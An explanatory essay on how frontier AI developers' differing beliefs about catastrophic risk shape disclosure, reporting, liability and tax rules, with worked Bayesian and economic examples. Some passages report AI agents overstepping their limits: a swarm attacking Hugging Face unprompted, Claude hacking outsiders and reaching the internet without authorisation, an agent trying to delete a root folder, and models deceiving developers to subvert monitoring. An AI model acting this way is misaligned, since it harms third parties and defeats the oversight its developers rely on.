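# Differing developer beliefs about AI risk and the design of disclosure and reporting rules

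## What is a developer's belief about risk, and what can a rule make it disclose?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models are a subset of foundation models, which take large amounts of data and computing power to build and which others adapt to many uses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, gave models from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI as examples of the frontier in early 2025.

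"Most capable" is too vague for a law, so laws use numerical thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, is a "large" one and has heavier duties, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue figure. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has suggested an alternative to revenue. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework that would also cover a company that trains very large models and spends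 more than $1 billion a year on AI research, regardless of its revenue.

These laws mainly address harms that are rare and very large. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition sets a threshold for the size of the harm but not for its probability, so a developer that thinks such an incident is nearly impossible can read "foreseeable and material"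 quite differently from one that expects it within a few years.

Most victims of an incident like this would never have bought the product. Economists call such harm external because it falls on people other than the developer and the paying user. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) distinguishes it from internal harm, which falls on the user, for instance when a system manipulates people into choices that leave them worse off. A user who foresees internal harm can decline to buy, and the developer loses a sale, but declining to buy doesn't protect anyone from the effects of other people's purchases. The developer may suffer from those effects too, but only as one party among many, so it has less reason to prevent them than society does.

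That would justify some regulation even if everyone agreed on the probability of severe harm from AI. But experts disagree about it, as Bommasani and colleagues note, and so do the companies that decide what to build. A developer's belief about risk is the probability and size of the harm it expects. This belief affects how long the developer tests a model, which safeguards it pays for and whether it releases the model at all. Two companies with the same model and sales forecast may well act differently if one puts the probability of a disaster at 1 percent and the other at 20 percent. To predict what developers will do, a regulator has to know something about what they expect.

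Another reason for a regulator to ask what a developer believes about risk is that the developer may know more. The company has watched the model through training and has run tests that no official has seen. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) describe an "inherent information deficit between industry and government" and note that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act failed to address foundation models altogether. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that most of them acknowledge no such risks in public. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a company that says nothing is managing its risks well or not managing them.

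### Different facts, or different judgements of the same facts

Suppose a regulator learns that two developers expect very different things. One developer may have seen evidence that the other has not, which is a difference in information. Or both may have seen the same evidence but started with different priors, the beliefs each held before seeing it. People often confuse these two kinds of difference, and a small calculation shows why they should not.

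Suppose that before any testing, developer A thinks a certain kind of model has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, and developer B thinks the chance is 20 percent. A test then gives a worrying result. Both developers see it in full and agree that a dangerous model is five times as likely as a safe one to produce it. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, each developer multiplies its odds of danger by five. A's odds rise from 1:99 to 5:99, a probability of 5/104, or nearly 5 percent. B's odds rise from 1:4 to 5:4, a probability of 5/9, or about 56 percent.

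The gap between their probabilities has grown from 19 percentage points to about 51, though neither has made a mistake or hidden anything. B's odds are still about 25 times A's, as they were before the test, because evidence that both parties read in the same way multiplies both sets of odds by the same number.

More evidence does bring A round in the end. If further tests, each independent of the last, give equally worrying results, the probabilities run like this:

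| Worrying results seen | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 20% |
| One | 5% | 56% |
| Two | 20% | 86% |
| Three | 56% | 97% |

A is always two results behind B. That may be tolerable if tests are cheap and the model stays in the laboratory while they run, but less so if A releases the model after the first test.

If both developers instead start at 20 percent and only B runs the test, A stays at 20 percent while B moves to 56. If B then publishes the result, A moves to 56 percent as well. To someone who hears only the numbers before publication, this case looks much like the earlier one, with one developer worried and the other fairly calm. But publishing the result resolves the disagreement only in this case.

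The developers might also disagree about the figure of five, which the example assumes they both accept. A might regard the test as contrived and think a safe model almost as likely to fail it as an unsafe one. This would also be a difference in priors, but about the test, and the result would change A's belief even less.

In some fields, differences in starting beliefs hardly matter because the evidence eventually outweighs them. Two motor insurers with very different hunches about young drivers will reach similar estimates after a million claims. Frontier AI has no comparable record of the outcomes that SB 53 describes. Baker Botts wrote in November 2026 that, going by the incident reports leading developers had recently disclosed, no damage above $1 billion and no widespread deaths had occurred so far. That is good news, but it also means that estimates of these risks still depend heavily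 on prior beliefs.

Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people with the same priors must give an event the same probability if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge (each knows both, knows that the other knows them, and so on). The theorem does not apply to A and B because their priors differ. Even if real developers had the same priors, it would not apply to those that keep their expectations to themselves.

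The theorem still helps explain how much a regulator can learn from a bare number. When people share priors, they can learn a good deal about the evidence behind someone's opinion just by hearing it. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), call such an opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". A regulator that hears "5 percent" from a developer cannot treat the figure that way, because it might come from a low prior and an alarming test, or from a middling prior and no test at all. Only in the first case does the developer have a test result, which the regulator badly needs to see.

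Real disagreements about risk surely come from both different priors and different information. Guerreiro and colleagues, whose formal model concerns developers more optimistic than society, emphasize priors and treat the gap as "honest disagreement under uncertainty". Kolt and colleagues are mainly concerned with the information that governments lack. The relative size of the two matters a good deal for policy, because a rule that makes companies share their files can close only the part of the gap that comes from unequal information.

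### Evidence, judgement and intention

A rule can require a developer to disclose three kinds of content: evidence (what has happened), judgement (what the developer thinks will happen), and intention (what the developer will do), but it cannot require the developer to hold a particular belief.

Evidence covers test results and incidents. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report the results of internal and external safety evaluations, incidents that caused serious harm, near misses, and signs of dangerous capabilities such as deception or biological skills useful for making weapons. Their list does not include a probability of catastrophe. The great advantage of evidence is that people who disagree about risk can still use it. A regulator with developer B's prior can take a result from developer A, ignore A's reassuring interpretation, and calculate the risk itself. Outsiders can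 also check the evidence, at least in principle, by repeating the test or reading the logs.

Judgement is the developer's view of how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Others can't check it by repeating a test. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. If Developer A sincerely says that it sees about a 5 percent chance of danger, it has a fair claim to that exemption, however low the number looks to Developer B. The law probably needs the exemption, because a company that faced penalties for sincere estimates would stop giving them. Events also provide little check on these estimates, since the absence of a disaster would be consistent with both the 5 percent estimate and the 56 percent estimate.

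A developer's intention is what it plans to do if a model reaches a given threshold. SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what protections it applies in response, and how it reviews those assessments and protections before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house. The developer must comply with its own framework, so a stated intention binds it in a way that a stated judgement cannot. It may change the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

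A promise is also weaker evidence of a developer's beliefs than it appears to be. Two developers could promise in identical words to stop at a threshold, even though one thinks it is decades away and gives up almost nothing by promising, while the other expects to reach it next year and gives up a lot.

In practice, whether a developer reports evidence can depend on its beliefs about risk. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. One type of incident is a model using deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. The episode qualifies only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer is the first to decide whether it does. A developer with A's prior is more likely to conclude that it does not. If so, the state receives no report, and neither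 B's reading of the episode nor the regulator's is considered.

### The instruments

Disclosure is information a developer publishes. Reporting is information a developer gives to a public authority, which may keep it confidential. Certification is a statement by an outside party that a system or a company meets a set standard.

SB 53 relies on disclosure and reporting. A large frontier developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risk from models it uses internally, and these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The reason for the separate channel is that disclosing some facts about internal models carries security, intellectual-property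 and public-relations risks for the developer, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) points out. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill "very light-touch". *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes the bill's purpose as easing an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work and lawmakers who wait may leave society exposed. The law depends on companies to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, and it gives government bodies the power to check.

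Outside checks are arriving more slowly. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*. An audit certifies a company only if the auditor vouches that it meets a fixed standard, so private advice to the board does not count as certification.

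Other instruments act on conduct directly. Under pure liability, the developer pays an amount equal to the harm after it occurs. Under a tax on risk, the developer pays beforehand an amount equal to the harm the regulator expects. Approval rules forbid release until a public authority consents. Staged approval caps the number of users during a test and allows wider release only if the results are good enough.

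The United States had bills for some of these under discussion at the end of 2026, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and the MONITOR Act, which would require a licence for every advanced model before release. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary review and expressly authorised no mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Hashim and colleagues nevertheless think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

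Each of these instruments depends on somebody's belief about risk. Liability deters a developer only as far as the developer expects to pay. A tax is only as good as the regulator's estimate. Approval depends on how an official, who also has a prior, reads the test results. Under Anthropic's draft bill, as Baker Botts describes it, the Department of Commerce could block a model only by persuading a federal court that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 describes, with more than 50 people dead or badly hurt or damage above $1 billion. The judge would then have to decide, probably with A's experts on one side and B's on the other, how likely the harm must be to justify blocking the model.

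## How far do developers' expectations about AI risk differ?

The people who run AI companies often talk about risk, but they seldom say how likely they think a particular harm is. One executive may mean human extinction and another a costly cyberattack, so two executives who both sound worried may not expect the same thing. Any comparison of their expectations has to start by identifying the harm each had in mind.

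### What company heads and scientists have said

Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, gives one of the more specific warnings in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He describes an incident in July 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked the company Hugging Face during an internal hacking test, though nobody had asked them to. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that similarly disregarded its developer's wishes could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

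This forecast includes a date and a size, which is more than a hundred times SB 53's threshold of $1 billion, but no probability. Amodei writes that such a swarm "could be capable" of the attack, which someone could honestly write whether they put the chance at 2 percent or 40 percent.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has warned of different harms at different times. NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI 'Doom'* cites an essay he wrote in 2015, and Guerreiro and colleagues quote a 2025 interview. Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate* also reports a warning from Coxon, a researcher who had recently left Anthropic.

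| Speaker | Date | Harm in question | Time given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 2015 | Superhuman AI as "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence | None | NDTV |
| Altman | 2025 | Serious, or potentially serious, cyber and biological problems | Short term | Guerreiro and colleagues |
| Amodei | September 2026 | Takeover of the internet, with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars | 6–12 months | Amodei |
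| Coxon | September 2026 | Technologies that "could kill us all" | By the end of the decade | Hindustan Times |

None of the four statements includes a probability for the harm. In 2015, Altman ranked AI against other threats, but the greatest threat to humanity's existence could still be unlikely if the others are even less likely. His 2025 remark is compatible with almost any view about extinction. Amodei told CNN that he "agrees more than he disagrees" with Coxon, which leaves open whether he disagrees about the deaths, the date or the blame.

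The disagreement is plainer among scientists. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google to speak openly about the threats AI might pose to humanity, while Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, and Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta dismissed such concerns as overblown, as Guerreiro and colleagues recount. All three have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. They have had access to much the same public research for decades, so they probably disagree more because of different priors than different information. Their dispute is good evidence that experts differ, but it is weak evidence about the people who decide when a frontier model is ready for release, since none of the three now makes that decision.

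A leader's position on slowing down is closer to a decision than a stated belief about risk is, but it is still an imperfect guide to what that leader expects. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for developers to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Sam Altman agreed on "the need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply fully endorsed Amodei's plan, which also calls for limits agreed among companies and then among governments.

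Three rival chief executives had endorsed slower progress, but this does not show that they now expect similar harm. People's views on slowing down depend on what they think the extra time would achieve, as well as on how much harm they expect. Earlier, in 2023, Musk backed a campaign for a six-month halt. Amodei writes that the idea made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, and nobody could say what they would do with the extra months. Musk and Amodei could have disagreed about that halt while agreeing exactly about the danger. Altman, in the 2025 interview, called the risks real and said the only way to address them was "to ship product and learn".

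### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It launched with 1,134 signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They ask the United States to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026), but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

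People with very different expectations can sign a request like that. Suppose the tools cost $1 billion to build and would halve the damage from a disaster that would otherwise cost $500 billion. They would then save $250 billion if the disaster came, so they are worth building at any probability above 0.4 percent. Developer A from the earlier example, who sees a 1 percent chance of danger, should sign, and so should developer B, who sees 20 percent. (Households buy fire extinguishers without expecting a fire.)

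Employees did not have to defy their employers to sign the open letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces a supportive statement from OpenAI, which says that "at some point in the future" AI development may accelerate so much that the world needs to pace it. The signatures show that concern about speed is respectable at these companies, including among their leaders, but we can't tell from them how many non-signers disagreed, had never seen the letter, or thought it too weak.

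### What the companies' risk ratings measure

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, which is roughly the risk that a model does something catastrophic that a well-informed, reasonable person would find unethical or clearly objectionable. Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. Before that, Anthropic had called the risk "very low but not negligible" for its model Claude Opus 4.6, and a later report had rated it still very low but higher than before.

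The reasoning behind the label is unusually explicit. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out how the company defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic divides possible misalignment into the kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that would show up across a broad range of situations ("pervasive"), and unknown kinds that appear only in particular contexts. For each kind, the risk is a product:

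risk = *p* × *h* × *u*

Here *p* is the probability that a given kind of misalignment exists, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop. The total is the sum over all kinds.

The values that go into the formula are easier to dispute than the formula itself. Anthropic judges severe, pervasive misalignment that it has not detected to be "very unlikely", and thinks catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". thezvi accepts the first judgement but rejects the second, because such misalignment would by definition have already got past Anthropic's checks, so they would probably not stop the damage. He also mentions a test in which Claude had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, which Anthropic noticed only when the OpenAI incident prompted it to review its records.

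Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic and a critic both put *p* at 1 percent, but Anthropic expects safeguards to miss 40 percent of the harm and the critic expects them to miss 90 percent. Anthropic's estimate of the risk is then 0.4 percent of *h*, and the critic's is 0.9 percent. A second critic who shares the first one's doubts about safeguards but takes "very unlikely" to mean 5 percent would estimate 4.5 percent, about 11 times Anthropic's figure, even though all three could describe the misalignment in the same words.

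According to thezvi, Anthropic's argument still led to "very low", but the company raised its risk rating to "low" because it had become less sure of the argument. Such doubt is a good reason to raise an estimate of expected harm. If a company is 90 percent sure that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent, but allows a 10 percent chance that its argument is wrong and the true figure is 5 percent, its overall estimate should be 0.59 percent. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The new rating may therefore reflect Anthropic's reduced confidence in its methods more than any newly discovered danger. Axios quotes a similar admission that Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased internal model called Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in what its models could do.

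Axios reported that in August OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. On 1 September OpenAI rated the model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. This rating describes what a model is able to do, whereas Anthropic's "low" describes the harm Anthropic expects with its safeguards in place. A powerful but well-guarded model could therefore be Critical on OpenAI's scale and low risk on Anthropic's.

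OpenAI's "Critical" and Anthropic's "low" refer to different dangers, so they don't show that OpenAI expects more harm than Anthropic does. Anthropic's report leaves cyberattacks out of its main categories of risk, which thezvi finds odd. Ratings from one company over time are easier to compare, although Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons between its last two reports.

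A better way to find out whether two parties judge risk differently is to have both assess the same model. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, has done this for Anthropic's claims about the risk that automated research and development speeds up AI research beyond anyone's control. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which rated this risk "very low", and found that it would probably have rejected the rating on the report's evidence alone. It agreed with the rating only because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

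METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's August report and much other non-public data when it wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about how close the danger was, because it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

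### What surveys add

A survey could in principle avoid much of this trouble by asking many people at frontier developers for anonymous estimates of the probability of one defined harm by one date. Each of the studies below lacks at least one of these features.

Karger and colleagues (2026), whom Guerreiro and colleagues cite in support of their own model, found substantial disagreement among experts and the public about AI's economic effects. This is a reason not to treat experts as a bloc. But an economist can expect both enormous growth and a high chance of disaster, or little of either, so the finding doesn't extend to beliefs about catastrophic risk. It also doesn't show what the staff of any particular developer expect.

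For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of AI agents for about an hour each. Every participant rated how relevant various risks were to their own product, then ranked five of the relevant ones by how important they were to address. Participants also traced the causes and consequences of one risk their team had tried to reduce.

The developers worried most about whether their products worked. Of the 35, nineteen mentioned inaccurate models, ten mentioned attacks through the tools and data that an agent uses, and eight mentioned agents that break their rules. A cybersecurity team had already flagged one participant's agent for trying to find and delete a root folder, which holds everything else on a computer. Participants put product and business risks ahead of effects on society such as job losses, and they hesitated over safeguards that might delay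 the work or make the product less valuable.

All 35 interviewees worked at IBM and built products on top of foundation models, so the study does not cover staff at the frontier developers listed in the California report. The interviewer also worked at IBM, which may have made some people more guarded and others more frank. The results show which risks developers attend to and in what order, not how probable they think those risks are. If frontier developers resemble these teams, though, a regulator who asks for an estimate of external harm may sometimes be asking for a number nobody in the company has worked out.

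Anthropic surveys its employees, but mainly about how they use its models. METR recommended that the company change the surveys' framing, enlarge the sample and offer more detailed answer options. Even with those changes, the surveys would measure how useful a model is for research, which is one input to a risk estimate.

### Do they mean it?

Developers' statements about AI risk may not simply reflect what they believe. A chief executive who says that AI is dangerous may believe it, but may also want customers to think the product is powerful, or want rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation gets it accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (bending rules to suit the company they are meant to restrain). Amodei (2026) had warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* against thinking about AI risk in "a quasi-religious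 way", but Quartz thought the essay also read as a "positioning statement". Outlook India points out that the September statements came after Anthropic had begun the process of selling shares to the public and xAI had raised $20 billion to build more AI.

The commercial motive for warning about AI risk is less obvious than it sounds, because a developer who says its own systems might take over the internet is unlikely to reassure investors and invites costly regulation. Some of these warnings are surely sincere, but it is hard to tell which from the warnings alone.

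Reassuring beliefs about risk can also serve a developer's interests. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. One concerns a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later retreated from the claim. A company known for its warnings had chosen the reassuring interpretation of its own failure. Amodei has since accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

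A statement is strong evidence that a company is worried about AI risk only if a worried company is much more likely than a calm one to make it. Suppose an observer thinks a company's leaders are equally likely to be privately worried or privately calm. If worried leaders would issue a public warning 80 percent of the time, and calm ones 60 percent of the time because warnings win attention and goodwill, then a warning should raise the observer's estimate that the leaders are worried only from 50 percent to 57 percent. If worried leaders would hold back their best model for four months 30 percent of the time, and calm ones only 3 percent, then such a delay should raise the estimate from 50 percent to 91 percent. These figures are made up, but they show why people look for costly actions.

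In his reply to Calvin, Amodei gave several examples of Anthropic accepting a disadvantage for the sake of safety. He wrote that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready, and that it lost a good part of its lead as a result. Anthropic also blocks so many biology questions that competitors advertise their laxer filters, and it supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular. Calvin's list includes major actions that suggest less caution: $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a revised safety policy that drops the company's commitment to pause unilaterally.

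thezvi grants that Anthropic paid a real price for its cautious decisions, but thinks that other considerations forced its hand in several cases. The Mythos delay has more than one possible explanation. Amodei says that the limited release gave selected partners time to strengthen their defences. Guerreiro and colleagues describe it as a way to learn about the risks before wider deployment. A fairly calm company might want either of those things, in which case the 3 percent in the example is too low and the delay reveals less. At most it shows that Anthropic took cyberattacks seriously. It tells us little about how likely the company thinks a catastrophe caused by misalignment is. The computing deals are just as ambiguous, since a company that expected its rivals to build dangerous systems anyway might buy the same chips.

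Beliefs about risk also differ within a company. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the system card released with the Astra model, resigned in 2026. He did not, in the end, think the company was handling its risks acceptably, and he said that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough". Yet according to thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson is not especially worried about human extinction, and most of his concerns are more ordinary. Resigning in protest is a much bigger step than signing a statement, but even that doesn't show what probability someone puts on the worst outcomes.

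People who resign probably aren't typical of those who stay, but employees who stay and say nothing may still have concerns. The Hill reported in 2024 on a letter from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, who said that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns to anyone except their employers.

The public record doesn't show what probability Amodei, Altman or Musk privately gives to a catastrophe of the kind SB 53 describes, or which of them gives the highest. It also doesn't show how much of any difference between their estimates comes from different information rather than different priors. It is also unclear whether each company has one estimate that guides its decisions or many that are never reconciled.

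Whether developers are optimistic about AI risk is also uncertain. Guerreiro and colleagues assume in their model that they are, in line with a common concern that developers underestimate harm, but do not measure developers' optimism. Companies may keep building because they are optimistic, but they may equally have a grim view of the risk and either be indifferent to other people's losses or believe that someone else would build the same thing anyway. A prospective regulator can also be more optimistic in public than developers. In September 2026, according to NDTV, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower progress, while President Trump, whose government would have to regulate them, dismissed the warnings as exaggerated.

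## Why do liability and taxes fail when developers are more optimistic than society?

Economists usually recommend charging whoever causes harm to others, so that a developer weighs the harm against its revenue and a regulator does not have to tell it when to release. They call such a charge a Pigouvian tax, and they count both liability and a tax on risk as examples. But a developer that thinks the danger is slight may expect to pay very little.

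Guerreiro and colleagues model this problem formally. In the abstract of the May 2026 version, they claim that Pigouvian taxes don't achieve the best outcome when regulators can't observe what developers expect, and that a two-stage approval process "achieves the socially optimal outcome". Both claims hold within the model, but they are narrower than they sound.

### How the model works

A single developer has a finished AI product and makes decisions in two periods, which stand for the short run and the long run. In the first period, the developer chooses how many people to sell licences to, from nobody to the whole population, and those users' experience may show how harmful the product is. In the second period, the developer decides whether to sell to everyone or withdraw the product.

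The chance of learning something rises with the number of period-one users:

chance of learning = (*μ* / *κ*)^*α*

Here *μ* is the number of users, *κ* is the smallest number that guarantees an answer, and *α* is a number between 0 and 1. When *α* is 0.5, a quarter of *κ* gives a 50 percent chance of an answer. Early users therefore add more to that chance than later ones, and because the model has no fixed cost of testing, testing with at least a few users is always worthwhile.

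A licence gives its user a benefit *u*, less whatever internal harm *i* the user expects. The developer is a monopolist and charges exactly that difference, so its revenue equals the users' net benefit. Each licence also does a little external harm to every household. If *e* is the expected harm to one household and there are *N* households, society should release the product to everyone at once when

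*u* − *i* ≥ (*N* + *χ*) × *e*

The symbol *χ* is the developer's own exposure, which is 1 if it suffers as much as one household and 0 if it doesn't suffer at all. An unregulated developer applies the same condition but replaces *N* + *χ* with *χ* and uses its own estimate of *e*. Even without optimism, it would ignore nearly all the harm.

When the condition fails, each licence sold in period one does more harm than good on average. Selling some may still be worthwhile for the sake of the information. The number depends on what the paper calls the information benefit-cost ratio:

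*Λ* = [*β* / (1 − *β*)] × (expected gain per licence in period two with the answer in hand) / (expected loss per licence in period one)

The weight on period two is *β*. The gain on the top line comes only from results good enough to justify release, since a withdrawn product gains and loses nothing. The best test then has

*μ* = *κ* × (*α* × *Λ* × *N* / *κ*)^(1 / (1 − *α*)) users, up to a maximum of *κ*.

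### An example with two optimists

Suppose 100,000 people might use the product and 50,000 testers would guarantee an answer. Let *α* and *β* both be 0.5, so that the two periods count equally. There is no internal harm, and the developer has no exposure of its own. In each period a licence is worth 10 to its user and does a total of either 5 or 25 of harm to everyone else. Nobody knows which until a test succeeds. (In the paper a successful test still leaves some doubt. Here it settles the matter.)

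Society thinks the two harm figures are equally likely, so it expects a licence worth 10 to cause harm of 15, a net loss of 5. If it knew which figure was correct, it would release the product only if that was the lower one, and would then gain 5 per licence. The lower figure has a probability of one half, so the expected gain is 2.5. The ratio *Λ* is therefore 2.5/5, or 0.5, and the best test has 50,000 × (0.5 × 0.5 × 2)², or 12,500, users.

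The formula stops at 12,500 users because one more tester would cost exactly what the extra information is worth. At that point, the chance of an answer is 50 percent, and another tester costs society 5 and raises that chance by 1 in 50,000. The answer is worth 250,000 in period two, or 2.5 on each of 100,000 licences, so the increase in chance is also worth 5. Averaged over the two periods, society expects to gain 31,250 from testing.

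Suppose developer A gives a 60 percent chance to the low harm figure, and developer B gives it 80 percent. Unlike in the earlier example about test results, where B was the worried one, both developers here are optimists, and B is the more optimistic. Without regulation, either would sell to all 100,000 people in both periods, even after a bad result, because it bears none of the harm. Society would expect to lose 500,000.

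### Liability

Proposition 3 of the paper shows that a law making developers pay in full for harm after it occurs works perfectly if developers share society's beliefs. The developer's profit then equals society's gain, so the developer voluntarily runs the 12,500-user test and withdraws the product when it should.

Developer A doesn't share those beliefs. It expects harm of 13, and therefore a loss of 3 on each tester, followed by a gain of 3 per licence (60 percent of 5). Its ratio is 1, and it tests on 50,000 people. Developer B expects harm of only 9 from a licence worth 10, so it expects an immediate profit, skips the test and sells to all 100,000 people. Under society's beliefs, the expected gain is zero with A and minus 125,000 with B.

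Both companies would pay in full for any harm they cause, but B doesn't expect the harm to be 25. Liability still cuts society's expected loss to a quarter of what it would be without regulation, because B faces a certain bill once the harm is clear and withdraws, but only after everyone has been exposed. If a test is inconclusive, liability can also lead to the wrong decision afterwards. For example, if society expects harm of 12 after seeing the results and B expects 9, B will keep selling.

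### Taxes paid beforehand

Under an ex-ante tax, the amount a developer pays doesn't depend on its own opinion of the harm. If the tax equals the regulator's estimate, the developer pays 15 per licence in period one and either 5 or 25 in period two, depending on what the test found. A and B now both lose 5 on every tester, just as society does.

Even with liability and taxes, optimistic developers test on too many people. They value the test more than society does because they think it is more likely to clear the product. Developer A expects a later gain of 3 per licence. Its ratio is 0.6, its test has 18,000 users, and society expects to gain 30,000. Developer B expects a later gain of 4 per licence. Its ratio is 0.8, its test has 32,000 users, and society expects to gain 20,000.

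Taxes can still get the final release decision right, although the abstract omits this. In the example, a tax of 5 allows the release of a good product and a tax of 25 stops a bad one, whatever A and B believe. The developers' hidden beliefs instead distort the size of the test. This matters because a test on 32,000 people exposes 19,500 more than it should, but it is a smaller failure than "taxes fail" suggests.

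A regulator that knew each developer's beliefs could also correct the size of the test. Proposition 4 gives the correction, a surcharge that cancels the extra value an optimist sees in testing. In the example, the surcharge on a test of 12,500 users is 25,000 for A and 75,000 for B, and both would then choose a test of that size. But the regulator has to find out what they believe, and if it relies on their reports, each can claim to hold society's odds and pay no surcharge. By each developer's own estimate, this would raise A's expected profit from 31,250 to 45,000 and B's from 31,250 to 80,000.

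Under this scheme, then, developers gain by exaggerating the danger, whereas people usually worry that a company will understate risk to get permission. Whether a developer overstates or understates risk depends on what the regulator does with its answer. A later section considers whether any scheme could give developers an incentive to report honestly.

Without reports, the regulator can still tax every developer at the same rate per licence. Under the best such tax (Proposition 5), the regulator charges nothing in period two if the product is good for society and takes the whole price if it isn't, so every developer makes the right final decision. In period one it picks a rate that suits the average developer, so some developers test too much and others too little.

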